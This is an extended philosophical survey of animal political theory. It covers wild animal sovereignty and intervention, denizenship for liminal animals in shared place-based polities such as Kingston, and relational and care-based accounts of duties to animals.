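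Wolves cannot negotiate, so it is not obvious what diplomacy with them would involve. Donaldson and Kymlicka describe a modest version in an earlier reply to critics. Some field researchers have won the trust of wild animals by respecting the animals' right to tell them to "get lost" and by helping when the animals sought help. Diplomacy on this model would mostly mean keeping a distance, watching where animals go and what they avoid, and changing human plans in response. Humans would still write the terms, interpret them and punish the people who broke them.

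In *Politically Engaged Wild Animals*, Papadopoulos discusses the political theorist Dinesh Wadiwel's warning that any scheme relying on human representatives for wild animals risks replacing open domination with a less visible form of human supremacy. Papadopoulos suggests that wild animals' behavior already carries political meanings, though unintended ones, and that humans could learn to listen for them. That would help with simple messages such as avoidance, but it is hard to see how a herd's behavior could settle the route of a planned railway.

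Donaldson and Kymlicka's newer work also changes who does the governing, stressing social groups such as wolf packs, beaver families, the nested families and clans of savannah elephants, and sperm whale societies of up to twenty thousand members. An elephant matriarch leads her family in its dry-season range, and other norms and leaders may take over when families gather into larger groups. This partly answers Horta's objection that sovereignty requires someone to make decisions for the community. But the answer covers only social animals. A frog has no society to govern, so it can claim at most protection for its habitat, and frogs are much more typical of wild animals than elephants are.

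### Horta's case for intervention

In a population that neither grows nor shrinks, each parent is replaced, on average, by one surviving offspring, and the rest die before they can breed. *Humanitarian Intervention in Nature* (Mannino 2015) repeats some rough figures. A lioness may have 20 cubs in her life, so about one in ten lives to replace a parent. A mouse may have 1,000 young, a trout 20,000 and a cod a million or more, and for the cod the survival rate is around two in a million. Biologists have called animals like the lion, which have few young and invest heavily in each, K-strategists, and animals like the cod r-strategists. Most animals are r-strategists.

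Horta bases his argument on these numbers. An animal that starves or gets eaten soon after birth has had almost no time to enjoy anything, and its death is usually painful. Since such lives vastly outnumber the others, he concludes that suffering far outweighs happiness in nature. He thinks people miss this because they picture wild animals as healthy adult mammals.

The amount of suffering could be much smaller than these death figures suggest, because many of a cod's young die as eggs or tiny larvae, and nobody knows whether a larva can feel anything. But animals that certainly do feel also suffer a great deal. *The Problem of Predation in Zoopolis* (Cormier and Rossi, 2016) cites an estimate that predators kill between 51 and 82 per cent of the 73,000 to 86,000 young gazelles that join the Serengeti population each year. At Gombe in Tanzania, chimpanzees kill between 15 and 35 per cent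 of the red colobus monkeys annually.

*Zoopolis* says that a sovereign community must be able to meet the challenges it faces and give its members a setting in which they can flourish. Donaldson and Kymlicka argue that wild animals meet this standard because they have evolved to survive in their conditions. Horta replies that most individual animals do not survive even though their populations do, and that a theory of animal rights is supposed to be about individuals.

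Horta then answers the arguments against intervening. He argues that autonomy is no reason to withhold help from an animal that would otherwise die in its first week. Donaldson and Kymlicka compare a life without danger to the impoverished life of an overprotected child, but Horta notes that adults would pull children out of a river full of crocodiles even if the children found it thrilling. Wild animals often resist rescue, but a trapped dog also fights its rescuer out of fear, and would presumably accept the help if it understood. Donaldson and Kymlicka compare interference with the Nazi invasion of Poland, but Horta says the invasion was wrong because the invaders meant to profit at the Poles' expense. Finally, Donaldson and Kymlicka can hardly hold that dependence on humans is bad in itself, since they think domesticated animals can live well while depending on us.

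Horta concludes that most wild animals live in "irretrievably failed states". An ordinary failed state once worked, or might work again after a period of help, but wild animals have no better condition to return to. Helpers would have to create one, if necessary by changing which animals eat which. Before anyone tries this, he recommends research, along with the vaccination, emergency feeding and rescue that Donaldson and Kymlicka already accept.

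### What help sovereignty permits

Cormier and Rossi set out three conditions under which *Zoopolis* allows outside help. The community must have suffered a natural or human-made catastrophe, the help must support or restore the community's self-government, and the animals must not reject the help. When all three conditions hold, humans are normally obliged to help, not just permitted to.

Vaccinating against a new parasite that threatens a whole ecosystem would meet these conditions, and so would repairing damage that humans have caused. Donaldson and Kymlicka also permit small acts of compassion that do not change the wider system. Kymlicka says that a hiker who sees a predator about to strike may make a noise to warn the prey.

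Donaldson and Kymlicka reject providing for wild animals permanently. Kymlicka argues that if humans guaranteed one species its food, it would multiply and harm other species, which humans would then have to protect. Each intervention would require another, until every species lived behind its own fence with its own food supply and humans controlled its breeding. Donaldson and Kymlicka call this turning nature into a zoo. They think sanctuaries suit formerly farmed animals, whose life there is freer than their life before, but would confine a falcon or a songbird.

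Horta tests this with a case in which humans supply both food and contraceptives, so that the population does not outgrow its food. He says that Donaldson and Kymlicka would forbid this even if it did no harm. Mannino, who also favours large-scale intervention, argues that single and systematic acts of help differ only in degree. If the hiker has a reason to save one deer, the same reason applies to the next. That is true, but the harm to the wolves grows as more deer are saved. A hiker's noise only delays one wolf's meal, but the wolves would starve if hikers protected every deer.

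### Competence and failure

Donaldson and Kymlicka first reply to the charge that wild communities fail by observing that every society fails some test. Murder is almost a hundred times more common in some Latin American and African countries than in some East Asian ones, yet nobody would let Japan declare Honduras a failed state and take it over to make Hondurans safer. Powerful states would use such a licence as a cover for greed or prejudice, they argue, and Hondurans have an interest in leading their own way of life, which includes the freedom to make their own mistakes, even if this makes them somewhat less safe.

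Cormier and Rossi do not think the example applies to wild animals, whose rate of violent death is far higher than in any human society. Honduras can also adopt better policies, perhaps with foreign help, whereas gazelles will not develop a better defence policy and cod will not learn to look after their young. Cormier and Rossi therefore call predation a permanent catastrophe and compare it to a protracted genocide. They suggest that a community unable to protect its members from genocide lacks the competence that sovereignty requires.

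The comparison with genocide weakens Cormier and Rossi's argument. A people that cannot defend itself against genocide has an urgent claim to rescue, but it doesn't lose its right to self-government, and a rescuer who stayed on to rule would commit a second wrong. They could answer that rescue among humans comes to an end, while protection from predators never would. That difference is real, but it means only that wild animals would need help indefinitely, not that they have no claim to run the rest of their lives.

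In their other argument, Cormier and Rossi assume for the sake of discussion that wild animals are competent. If sovereignty protects an interest in self-determination, they ask, whose interest does it protect in a community of both lions and gazelles? They argue that the lion's interest in hunting gives outsiders no reason to stand back, just as a patient who could survive only by killing a series of people for their organs would have no right to be left to do so. If the gazelles were human, they could secede and form a state without lions. Since they cannot, humans might in principle separate them from the lions by moving predators to sanctuaries, feeding them artificially produced meat and keeping human management almost invisible. Donaldson and Kymlicka say that such places would be zoos. Cormier and Rossi reply that fixed borders do not usually make human autonomy impossible, and that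 a gazelle in the wild has little autonomy if it spends its life trying not to be eaten.

Even so, Cormier and Rossi oppose large-scale intervention today. Their reason, known in the literature as the fallibility argument, is that ecosystems are so complex, and humans know so little about them, that trying to end predation would probably cause greater harm. They conclude that the duty to hold back is contingent and could become a duty to intervene once humans know enough.

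Milburn (2016), in *Nonhuman animals and sovereignty*, examines the failed-state charge most closely. He imagines an island where stoats live by killing rabbits, and a human country where marauders live by killing farmers. Both populations are stable, and the farmers have come to accept the killing. Everyone would still want to intervene in the human country, so stability does not make the island a success.

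In later replies, which Milburn quotes, Donaldson and Kymlicka accuse such critics of hypocrisy. They point out that nobody questions human sovereignty even though humans kill billions of animals a year by choice, whereas an orca has to kill. Donaldson adds that violence between species, as on the island, differs from violence within a species. They also argue that wild animals are outside the circumstances of justice, the philosophical term for conditions in which individuals can respect one another's claims and still survive.

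Milburn answers that a state can fail at something without being a failed state. Human states fail animals terribly, but they control what they do and can learn to do better, whereas animal communities never had that control. The distinction between species does not help either, since male lions kill other lions' cubs and many fish eat their own young, and opponents of speciesism should not attach such importance to species. The absence of the circumstances of justice is what one would expect in a failed state. He adds that if humans could change the conditions that force animals to kill, the killing would no longer be strictly necessary.

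In the 2025 book, Donaldson and Kymlicka add that many animal societies settle disagreements peacefully and live within their ecological means, while many human states do not. They suggest that animal politics is often more legitimate than human politics for this reason. The evidence on baboons and macaques does undermine the old view that bullies rule their groups. But a peaceful group can still lose most of its young to hunger and predators. Mannino also points out that a population's sustainability is good only if its members' lives are worth living.

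### Principle and ignorance

Some of these reasons for restraint would hold however much humans knew, but others would not. With greater knowledge, the fallibility argument would weaken, and so would much of the worry about escalating intervention. With the methods humans have now, providing food would lead to overpopulation and then to fences. A helper who could foresee and prevent the effects on other species would avoid this escalation.

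Mannino thinks the fallibility argument is weaker than it looks, even today. Humans have often done harm by interfering in nature for their own profit, but they have almost never intervened for the animals' sake. People also tend to judge harm they cause more severely than equal harm they allow. He adds that where nearly every newborn dies painfully, intervention could hardly make things much worse. This last point goes too far, because an intervention could also ruin the lives of longer-lived animals that are now doing well. Mannino himself wants a long phase of research and small trials first.

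The objection to zoos combines principles with a factual claim. Kymlicka says that permanent management would violate wild animals' right to live autonomously, even if it were feasible. He also rejects sacrificing the animals now alive so that their descendants, after generations of domestication, might be content in captivity. Better science would not change these principles, but they forbid only confinement and forced breeding control. The factual claim is that nothing gentler could reduce predation or hunger, and Cormier and Rossi's nearly invisible management challenges it.

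Animals' resistance to humans is also mixed evidence about whether they would refuse help. Donaldson and Kymlicka point to captive animals that escape, attack their keepers and refuse to work, often after years in human hands, so fear of the unfamiliar does not fully explain their resistance. This is good evidence that animals dislike captivity as humans have practised it but, as Cormier and Rossi note, not that a gazelle would rather be eaten than protected. A helper who better understood what animals want might find that they accept some kinds of help and refuse others, and the principle that a refusal counts would still apply.

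The value of leading one's own life does not depend on outsiders' ignorance. If Hondurans have a right to make their own mistakes, Japan has no right to rule them, however wise it is. But this argument may not extend to all animals. In the interview, Kymlicka admits that species with huge numbers of uncared-for young resemble a "chronically 'failed state'", and that the principled argument for their sovereignty is weak, so he turns to practical reasons. If humans changed how frogs reproduce, they might have to find other food for all the fish, birds and mammals that eat tadpoles, and some of those animals do benefit from sovereignty. For most wild animals, then, even Kymlicka's case against benevolent management depends heavily on what humans cannot yet do.

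His case against invasion is much stronger. Donaldson and Kymlicka point out that even if some animals would have been better off never being born, they are not necessarily better off dead. Short-lived animals are harmed by bulldozers and chemical spills just as long-lived ones are, and sovereignty can protect them from these even if it cannot protect them from herons. The danger of abuse also remains, because it comes from the stronger party's motives and power. A stronger party that learned more without becoming less greedy would therefore be more dangerous.

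Milburn offers a principle that would hold even if wild communities were failed states. A wolf cannot understand that killing is wrong, so it does not violate a deer's rights by killing it, however bad the death is for the deer. But the wolf has a right not to be shot or locked up by humans. The deer may have some claim to help, but not to help that violates the wolf's rights. This is an effective argument against policing predators, and it does not weaken as humans learn more. It is no reason to refuse food to a starving herd or medicine to a sick one, and Milburn accepts that even regular help of this kind could be respectful if it were not a cover for settlement or control.

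### Protectorates instead of sovereign states

Hooley (2022), in *Wild Animal Protectorates*, argues that sovereignty suits wild animals' interests poorly and that Donaldson and Kymlicka have to stretch the concept beyond recognition. His main objection is that the concept obscures how much human states must do to stop their own citizens from harming wild animals. Sovereign states normally guard their own borders and represent themselves abroad, which a population of caribou cannot do.

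Hooley proposes a new political category, the wild animal protectorate, based on human protected states. A protected state is typically a weaker state that keeps its internal government while a stronger one takes over some of its external affairs, as Britain conducted Brunei's foreign relations until 1984. Hooley thinks protectorates would handle borders, political representation and international protection better than sovereignty does.

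The two proposals are closer on external protection than their names suggest. Donaldson and Kymlicka also want human institutions to represent wild animals' claims and enforceable laws to keep out human intruders. They count protectorates and dependencies as forms of sovereignty. Under either scheme, humans could patrol a boundary, prosecute poachers and object to a railway on the animals' behalf.

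They differ more over where authority lies. If a forest is sovereign, human authority stops at its edge, and anyone who wants to intervene has to show that there is a catastrophe, that the help will leave the animals self-governing and that the animals do not reject it. A protector has continuing authority to protect, so it can act without an emergency, and it will usually decide what protection requires. One advantage is that somebody is clearly responsible. But France in practice ruled Tunisia and Morocco when they were its protectorates.

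A protectorate would therefore need a written limit on what the protector may do inside the territory. If the protector could only defend the territory against humans, it could do little that Donaldson and Kymlicka would forbid. If it could also act for the inhabitants' welfare, it might begin with vaccines and, as its knowledge grew, go on to Horta's redesign of predator-prey relations. Sovereignty is less open to this gradual expansion because the intervener must justify each intervention. But animals cannot enforce their sovereignty, so in practice it too would depend on the stronger party's willingness to keep its word.

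### Are these colonial categories?

In *First Nations, Citizenship and Animals* (2016), the anthropologist Paul Nadasdy argues that sovereignty and citizenship, which Donaldson and Kymlicka use as tools against colonialism, are themselves colonial categories. European states brought the idea that land divides into bounded territories, each with one supreme authority and a list of members, and they made Indigenous peoples describe themselves in those terms to be heard. Sorting animals into citizens and sovereign nations would extend that way of organising the world to them too. E-International Relations' *Colonial Animality* draws a related connection in Canadian constitutional law between settler colonialism and the concepts people use to argue about animals' legal status, including property, personhood, citizenship and sovereignty.

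The objection has practical consequences in northern Canada, where many Indigenous hunters regard moose and caribou as persons to whom they owe respect and see hunting as part of that relationship. Under Donaldson and Kymlicka's theory, hunting these animals violates their basic rights. Applying the theory could therefore mean overruling Indigenous peoples' own laws about animals, even though the theory takes the dispossession of those peoples as its model of injustice.

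Donaldson and Kymlicka now say that any account of politics between species must support decolonisation. In their recent work, they no longer assume that each territory has a single supreme authority, and they draw on Indigenous treaties under which separate peoples share the same land. In *Indigenizing wild animal sovereignty*, Papadopoulos also reworks the concept of sovereignty, using Indigenous philosophy and the idea of "grounded authority", which bases the right to govern on a proper relationship with the land.

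These changes partly answer Nadasdy's objection to exclusive territory, but they don't resolve the conflict over hunting. Donaldson and Kymlicka's remarks about orcas, which have to kill to live, could excuse people who have no other food, but they could not justify hunting as a valued relationship between persons, which is how many of the hunters understand it.

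## What is owed to animals that share a place with humans but not a society?

A city rat lives among humans but takes no part in their society, and it has no wilderness to go back to, so neither citizenship nor a territory of its own suits it. *Zoopolis* proposed a separate status, denizenship, for these liminal animals. Donaldson and Kymlicka's later work builds on that idea to explain how several societies could govern a place they all live in.

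### Residence without membership

Some liminal animals, such as brown rats and house mice, exist only alongside human buildings. Others, such as raccoons, crows and coyotes, moved into towns for food and shelter, or because they had lost their habitats elsewhere. Many people see them all as pests or invaders, and Kymlicka told GBS Schweiz that these animals have no protection from human violence.

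Cormier and Rossi explain that *Zoopolis* argues for denizenship by ruling out two alternatives. Returning liminal animals to the wild would take a lot of force and probably kill many of them, and most have no other place where they belong as individuals. Making them citizens would require trust and cooperation at close quarters, which most of them don't seek and couldn't manage. Kymlicka's example is the sparrow in his back yard. If she were a fellow citizen, he would have a duty to protect her from hawks, owls and raccoons, and he could do that only by caging her in some way. He thinks the extra safety would not be worth the loss of liberty.

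A denizen has a secure right to stay where it lives, so nobody may kill it or drive it out just for being there. The state also has a special responsibility to prevent others from stigmatising or exploiting denizens because of their looser status. In other respects, the two sides owe each other less than fellow citizens do. Donaldson and Kymlicka say that humans need not help raise young coyotes, make buildings and transport easier for them to use, or find them fulfilling work. In return, humans cannot expect coyotes to learn the manners of a city dog.

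The human precedents are groups that live in a country without taking full part in its society. The Amish in the United States are legally citizens but have opted out of much of the wider society. Migrant workers and foreign visitors may want to spend time in a society without becoming members of it. The Amish are the closer parallel because, as Cormier and Rossi point out, migrants usually contribute to the society around them and can form ties of trust with citizens, whereas liminal animals contribute little and mostly keep away.

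Expósito Teixeira (2025), in *Liminal Animals*, argues that humans owe these animals much more, including vaccination, veterinary care and sometimes food, and that the animals should count as full members of political communities. Kymlicka's sparrow example is a good argument against trying to protect the bird from everything, but not against vaccinating her, since a vaccine would leave her as free as before.

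### Sharing the risks

Living close together is dangerous for both sides. A coyote may attack a small dog, and rats can spread disease, while humans endanger animals with cars, windows, machinery and poison. Expósito Teixeira cites figures from a rescue centre in Somerset, England, where liminal animals were most often admitted as orphans between 2012 and 2021. Injuries were the second most common reason, and vehicles, windows, and garden and farm equipment caused many of them.

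Donaldson and Kymlicka want humans and animals to share fairly the risks they pose to each other. People often treat a slight danger from an animal as reason enough to remove it, while ignoring the much greater danger they pose to animals. A fair standard would apply to both sides. Humans already accept some road deaths in order to travel, so they cannot reasonably demand that their animal neighbours pose no risk at all. They would also have to reduce the hazards they create for animals where they reasonably can.

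Liminal animals also endanger one another. In these cases, *Zoopolis* weighs safety against freedom of movement, as Kymlicka does with the sparrow, but allows some protection. Donaldson and Kymlicka estimate that cats kill a hundred million birds a year in the United States, and Cormier and Rossi note that Donaldson and Kymlicka would accept measures to keep feral cats away from their prey.

Fairness rules out zero tolerance, but it is less clear how much humans must do to keep animals safe. For example, it is hard to say how many frog deaths would justify adding five minutes to everybody's drive to work.

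### Society-based and place-based polities

In *Zoopolis*, liminal animals had rights of residence in a society whose citizens were humans and domesticated animals. The newer work revises this by distinguishing two kinds of political community, or polity. A society-based polity governs a scheme of cooperation, and its members shape the rules and share the benefits and burdens. A place-based polity governs a region in which several self-governing societies live.

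Donaldson and Kymlicka complain that Western political thought has usually treated sharing a place and sharing a society as the same thing, by assuming that each society has its own territory. This assumption causes trouble even among humans. In Northern Ireland and Jerusalem, for example, no one group can have the territory to itself, so the groups need some way to share power over it. Donaldson told Meijer that she and Kymlicka have also stopped using the word "sovereignty", partly because some readers thought they were defending the existing nation state. They now speak of collective self-government.

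Some ecological theorists would replace nation states with polities based on natural regions. Donaldson and Kymlicka want both, because social animals, including humans, need to govern their own group life as well as the land they share with others.

Donaldson and Kymlicka use the word "commons" for a political community of humans and animals based on a shared place. The idea draws on old practices of sharing land and on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's studies of how separate communities manage a forest, pasture or aquifer they all rely on. Donaldson and Kymlicka treat animals as commoners, rather than as resources as traditional theories of the commons did. Every resident has a right to live there, use the place and be free from interference, and a responsibility to coordinate with the others and keep the place fit to live in. The residents need not like one another or want closer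 ties, and some may prey on others.

On this view humans are denizens too. A city resident would be a citizen of its society of humans and domesticated animals and a denizen of the wider commons, just as a crow is a member of its flock and a denizen of the commons. Denizenship would then no longer be a lower rank in someone else's society. The responsibilities would still fall almost entirely on humans, because only humans can work out whether a river is in decline and decide to use it less.

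### What Kingston could and could not do

Donaldson and Kymlicka apply the idea to their own city of Kingston, Ontario. Its municipality governs a society of humans and domesticated animals that roughly fills the urban and suburban area. Flocks of swans, colonies of crows and squirrels, beaver clans and coyote packs also live there. If the polity they share with the city's other residents were recognised, its boundaries would instead follow rivers, woods, feeding sites and the green corridors that lead out to the countryside. Its main purpose would be to protect this environment for all its inhabitants.

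The city could then no longer build highways or buildings or block waterways if doing so would endanger liminal animals or cut them off from what they need. It could still discourage coyotes from approaching people and dogs, because a coyote's right to live in Kingston doesn't include a right to come up to people's homes. Residents could store food out of coyotes' reach and use "hazing", which means scaring an animal off, for instance by shouting or waving, so that it learns to keep its distance.

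Animals could also influence what the city builds. Donaldson and Kymlicka cite Stanislav Roudavski, who describes birds as "discerning clients" of the built environment. Architects can watch which structures birds use and which they avoid, and revise a design at several stages. This resembles how the staff at VINE responded to their residents, except that nobody has to win the birds' trust.

The ban on hazardous building is difficult to interpret. Almost any road will kill some animals, so an absolute ban would stop nearly all construction. But if Kingston could simply weigh animals' safety against human convenience, the animals would usually lose, as the hogfish would lose their reef. The demand for fair risks suggests an answer in between. Kingston could build a road that people need if it paid for crossings and chose a less harmful route where one existed, even if that route cost more.

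Somebody would also need the power to stop the municipality. Donaldson and Kymlicka have no formula for setting up a body with that power or drawing its boundaries. They imagine something like "interstitial federalism", in which small communities of humans and animals gradually take back authority in the gaps that existing states leave. They admit that those who benefit from the present concentration of power will resist.

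Cochrane (2026), in *Interspecies Political Scales and the Question of Legitimacy*, asks why the human members would accept this new authority. He worries that the burdens would fall hardest on rural, coastal and Indigenous communities, which live closest to the land and depend on it most. He thinks people could come to feel solidarity with animals, as nation-builders once taught strangers to see each other as compatriots. However, excluded humans usually led the campaigns for their own inclusion, which animals cannot do.

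### The two treaties

Donaldson and Kymlicka also draw on two treaties from the Great Lakes region, where they live. They describe such treaties as relationships that the parties must keep renewing, rather than one-time divisions of land. They add that the region's Indigenous peoples regard animals as nations and as parties to the treaties, and that settler governments have failed to recognise this.

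The Dish with One Spoon is an agreement that has long governed relations between the Haudenosaunee and Anishinaabe peoples. The dish is roughly the land and rivers that drain into the Great Lakes and the St Lawrence. All peoples, human and animal, eat from it with the same spoon, and there is no knife. Nobody owns the land, and everyone must care for it and leave enough for the others to continue their own ways of life. Authority over the land depends on maintaining this relationship with it.

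The Haudenosaunee made the Two Row Wampum treaty with Dutch settlers in 1613 and later renewed it with the English and French. The treaty is named after a belt of shell beads with two purple rows on a white background. One row stands for the settlers' ship and the other for the Haudenosaunee canoe, each carrying its people's own laws and customs down the same river. The Onondaga Nation, one of the Haudenosaunee nations, says that "neither will attempt to steer the other's vessel". The three white bands stand for lasting peace and friendship.

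The Dish establishes a shared duty to the place, and the Two Row limits interference in one another's affairs. Each principle would be dangerous without the other. A people that cared only about the shared land might start managing everyone else's lives for the land's sake, while one that cared only about non-interference might pollute the river and treat that as an internal matter. In Kingston, the duty to the place protects the beavers' stream from the city's engineers, and the limit on interference leaves the beavers to run their own colony.

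The treaties give less support to animals' basic rights. Cochrane observes that membership as Donaldson and Kymlicka conceive it would limit harm to animals far more than any of these Indigenous groups ever has. The history of the treaties is also a warning, since settler states repeatedly broke them once they had the power to.

### Where human denizens differ

Cormier and Rossi accept some parallels between liminal animals and human denizens but identify two important differences. The first is that human denizens can obey a society's basic norms, whereas some liminal animals live by killing others. *Zoopolis* says that a state must protect its human denizens from being killed or left to starve. Cormier and Rossi therefore ask why humans should grant denizenship to animals that cannot follow even the most basic rules.

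The newer theory has a partial answer. A fox that kills a pigeon breaks no rule of its own society, and it never belonged to Kingston's society. It also has a right to stay because it has nowhere else to go, however it behaves. This explains why the city may not expel the fox, but it does not show that the pigeon has no claim to protection.

The second difference is in how a state can control numbers. If too many people opted out of a society's common duties, the state could encourage them to take part or, if that failed, require them to take on more. Rats cannot decide to have fewer young, and forcing citizens' duties on them would grossly violate their rights. *Zoopolis* recommends limiting their food and nesting sites, and providing corridors large enough for dispersal, competition and predators to keep numbers down. Cormier and Rossi reply that no state may starve its human denizens or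 deliberately make their deaths more likely, and conclude that these measures violate the animals' basic rights.

This is the stronger of their two objections, though it applies to some measures more than others. Sealing the bins in a new suburb before any rats depend on them mostly prevents rats from settling or breeding there, while removing the food of rats that already live there may starve them. But leaving a population alone is not always kinder. Expósito Teixeira cites research from Barcelona showing that young pigeons often starved to death in 1994 and 1995, and proposes painless population control to help the animals themselves. Contraception would spare many young animals a short, hungry life, but it would also put humans in charge of how another society reproduces, which is hard to reconcile with the Two Row principle.

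### A permanent lower class?

In ancient Athens, resident foreigners called metics lived and worked in the city but could not normally become citizens. The political philosopher Michael Walzer argued in 1983 that modern democracies were creating metics of their own, such as the Turkish "guest workers" in Germany, whose German-born children were sometimes ineligible for citizenship too. He held that a democracy must offer full political rights to everyone who lives in its territory, works in its economy and is subject to its laws. Joseph Carens argued that people become members of a society by making their lives there, and should therefore be able to become citizens. Bauböck notes that, largely because of such arguments, many now regard human denizenship as suspect unless it leads to citizenship. However, he thinks the commons suits relations with liminal animals.

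Kymlicka and Donaldson agree that the guest workers were wronged. In their chapter of Bauböck's *Democratic inclusion* (2018), they argue that the wrong was treating the workers as outsiders when they belonged to German society. Being affected by German policies or bound by German law did not set the workers apart, because German pollution also affects people in Poland and German law also binds tourists. Kymlicka and Donaldson use this argument to claim citizenship for domesticated animals. It also implies that a coyote that avoids people is not a metic, because it has not joined the society that withholds citizenship from it.

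That is a good answer for animals that keep to themselves, but it is less convincing for a pigeon that takes crumbs from the same people in the same square every day. Kymlicka allows that some denizens, human or animal, may in time show an interest in becoming citizens. Most liminal animals could not become citizens even if they wanted more protection, whereas people who opt out of a human society can usually opt back in. Cormier and Rossi argue that the animals' avoidance of humans is therefore weak evidence that they prefer the risks of being denizens.

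In *Denizenship and democratic equality* (2024), also a chapter of Bloks's *Democratic Boundary Problems*, Bloks and Häuser question whether migrants living as denizens need full political inclusion. Their standard is that denizens should be free from domination, meaning that no one has unchecked power to interfere with them, and should have the recognition people need for self-respect. They argue that many migrants can have both because they are still citizens of another state. A Canadian living in Denmark can go home if the Danes treat her badly, can ask Canada for diplomatic help, and is a recognised member of a political community elsewhere. The Athenian metics had no comparable protection from abroad.

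Bloks and Häuser still think denizens should have some political voice, such as a vote in local elections. They begin with migrants in unusually favourable conditions, who come from stable, influential democracies, live in well-ordered societies on good terms with their home state, and did not move out of economic need. Migrant workers from weaker countries have less protection. Stateless people and many refugees have no citizenship to fall back on, so Bloks and Häuser hold that both groups should have a secure path to citizenship.

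This reply shows that lasting denizenship need not make people unfree, but few liminal animals meet its conditions. A migrating goose can leave Kingston if life there becomes too bad. A house mouse has nowhere else to live, which makes it more like a stateless person. A coyote's pack gives it company and care but cannot protest to the city on its behalf. Kymlicka is also hard to cite in support of this argument, because Bloks and Häuser name him among the philosophers who think a democracy must put its settled migrants on a path to citizenship.

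The better defence of animal denizenship is therefore that liminal animals are not members of human society and mostly do not seek to be. This explains why they have no claim to citizenship, but it does not protect them from domination. A migrant's home state can object when the host state abuses its power. The coyotes of Kingston have no home state, so they would need a court or council within the commons that could stop the city's bulldozers, and humans would have to run it.

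## Which rival theories ground or limit duties by relationship?

Donaldson and Kymlicka give every sentient animal the same basic rights, then add duties that depend on how the animal is connected to humans. Several other philosophers give relationships a larger role. In their theories, humans may have no duty to help an animal they have no relationship with, and the animal may even lack moral status. Others think an animal's needs determine what humans owe it, wherever it lives.

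### A herd in a drought

Suppose a herd of wild antelope is starving because drought has killed the grass. Nobody has ever tamed or fed these animals, but people nearby could bring fodder and water at a modest cost. In a second version, the animals are just as hungry, but the grass died because people upstream dammed the river to irrigate their crops.

Donaldson and Kymlicka's answer to the first version depends on how bad the drought is. Under their conditions, people have no duty to help wild animals in an ordinary food shortage but could have one in a natural disaster. The two can be hard to tell apart, since calves and old animals die in ordinary dry seasons too. The second version is simpler because the dam imposes the burdens of human farming on another community, so the people who built it must repair the damage or compensate for it.

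### Helping those one has made vulnerable

Palmer (2015), in *Against the View That We Are Normally Required to Assist Wild Animals*, offers a rule that does not depend on how bad a drought is. She accepts that sentient animals matter morally, but she distinguishes harming others, which makes them worse off than they would have been without us, from failing to help them, which leaves them in a situation we did not create. On her view, everyone has a duty not to harm, but nobody has a general duty to make sacrifices to help others. Duties to help come from particular ties, above all from having made someone vulnerable. Parents therefore have to look after the helpless children they bring into the world, and humans have to look after the animals they breed to depend on them.

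She calls this the contextual view. Humans need not free truly wild animals from snowdrifts or bring them water in a drought, because humans have not bred, trapped or confined them. In the first version, people may feed the herd or leave it alone. In the second, the people who took the river away owe the animals help, as long as the help would work.

Palmer thinks that some help for wild animals, such as vaccinating them against a very painful disease, would probably prevent more suffering than it caused. She does not argue that help usually backfires, or that it would spoil some value in natural processes. Her view that people may leave wild animals alone therefore does not depend on human ignorance, as much of the case against managing them does.

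The contextual view is harder to defend when applied to people. Most of us think we should help the victims of a distant earthquake, though we did nothing to cause it. Palmer answers that economic and political structures now connect virtually all humans, and that these structures benefit some people while making others suffer. Faria (2015) objects in *Disentangling Obligations of Assistance* that nobody can trace every earthquake or disease back to such structures. If the duty to help depends instead on humans communicating and cooperating with one another, then people whose disabilities prevent them from doing so would have no claim to help.

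Faria also imagines two buttons that take the same effort to press. One makes every human immune to all lethal cancers, and the other does so only for those with whom we have morally relevant ties. The contextual view seems to require pressing the second button while allowing us to ignore the first, which is hard to believe. She reasons that a broken leg is as bad for someone when a falling tree causes it as when an attacker does. The interest in avoiding the injury has the same weight in both cases, so she concludes that we have reason to protect people and animals from both.

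This is a convincing argument against the claim that strangers have no right to our help at all, but it does not show that everyone has the same duty to help. If a driver breaks a pedestrian's leg, a bystander should call an ambulance, but the driver also owes her compensation. Faria herself says that the example of parents and children best supports a weaker view, on which special ties strengthen reasons to help that exist anyway. On that view, people near the antelope have some reason to bring water in a natural drought, and the dam's owners have a much stronger one. This view seems more plausible than Palmer's version and keeps most of that version's appeal.

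Many real droughts fall between the two versions. Palmer's *Climate Change and Wild Animals* describes shallow lagoons in Mexico's Yucatán Peninsula that are drying out, at least partly because of climate change. Endangered Central American tapirs can no longer find enough water there, and the conservation organisation WWF has proposed installing artificial sources. At Tomales Point in California, tule elk got extra water during an intense drought that climate change had probably made worse.

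In her 2015 paper, Palmer suggested that duties from climate change would be weaker than duties to animals humans have bred to be dependent, because the harm is less intentional and harder to predict. But she accepted that most sentient animals might now have ties to humans that create some duty to help. A theory that began as a defence of leaving wild animals alone could therefore require humans to give them a great deal of help. It is also hard to say who should provide it, since some people have burned far more fuel than others. Palmer thinks this matters less in practice because the work would generally fall to wildlife agencies and charities.

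### Care, attention and dependence

Feminist care theories also stress vulnerability, but they do not start from who caused it. Carol Gilligan's *In a Different Voice* (1982) contrasts moral reasoning about rights and rules with reasoning about what particular people in a relationship need. Joan Tronto's *Moral Boundaries* (1993) divides care into noticing a need, taking responsibility for it, doing the work, and seeing how the recipient responds. Josephine Donovan applied this approach to animals. She argued that humans should not kill or exploit animals because animals do not want this, and that anyone who pays attention can tell.

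On this approach, the antelope's hunger is reason enough to respond, whoever caused it. A good carer would put out water, watch whether the animals drank or fled, and change the arrangement if they fled. The dam would make its builders more responsible, but it wouldn't create the need for care.

Basing duties on care is a problem because people notice some needs and overlook others. In *Caring* (1984), Nel Noddings argued that the obligation to care depends on an existing relationship, or on the possibility of one in which the other can respond. She concluded that she was not obliged to care for starving children in Africa, because she could not do so without abandoning people to whom she already had obligations. She also wrote that she had no relation with rats and would not torture one, but would shoot it cleanly if she had the chance. Under a theory like this, people might owe very little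 to a herd that lived far away or that nobody liked.

Tronto's version gives care theorists a better answer. She argues that power affects who notices whose needs, and that privileged people can often ignore needs that others have to deal with. A society can correct for this by making it somebody's job to notice. A wildlife service, for instance, could monitor remote herds that people would otherwise overlook. But the service would find far more animals in need than it could help, so it would require a principle besides attentiveness to decide which to help first.

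Another strand of feminist thought bears on how animals take part in politics. The legal scholar Maneesha Deckha supports Donaldson and Kymlicka's proposals but worries, in *The Politics of Everyday Lives*, that they treat social and emotional life as merely a basis for politics. Second-wave feminists insisted that "the personal is political" because power also shapes life in the home. Feminists later developed the idea of "everyday citizenship", which counts raising children and caring for others as civic acts. The idea was especially important where states had denied women formal citizenship.

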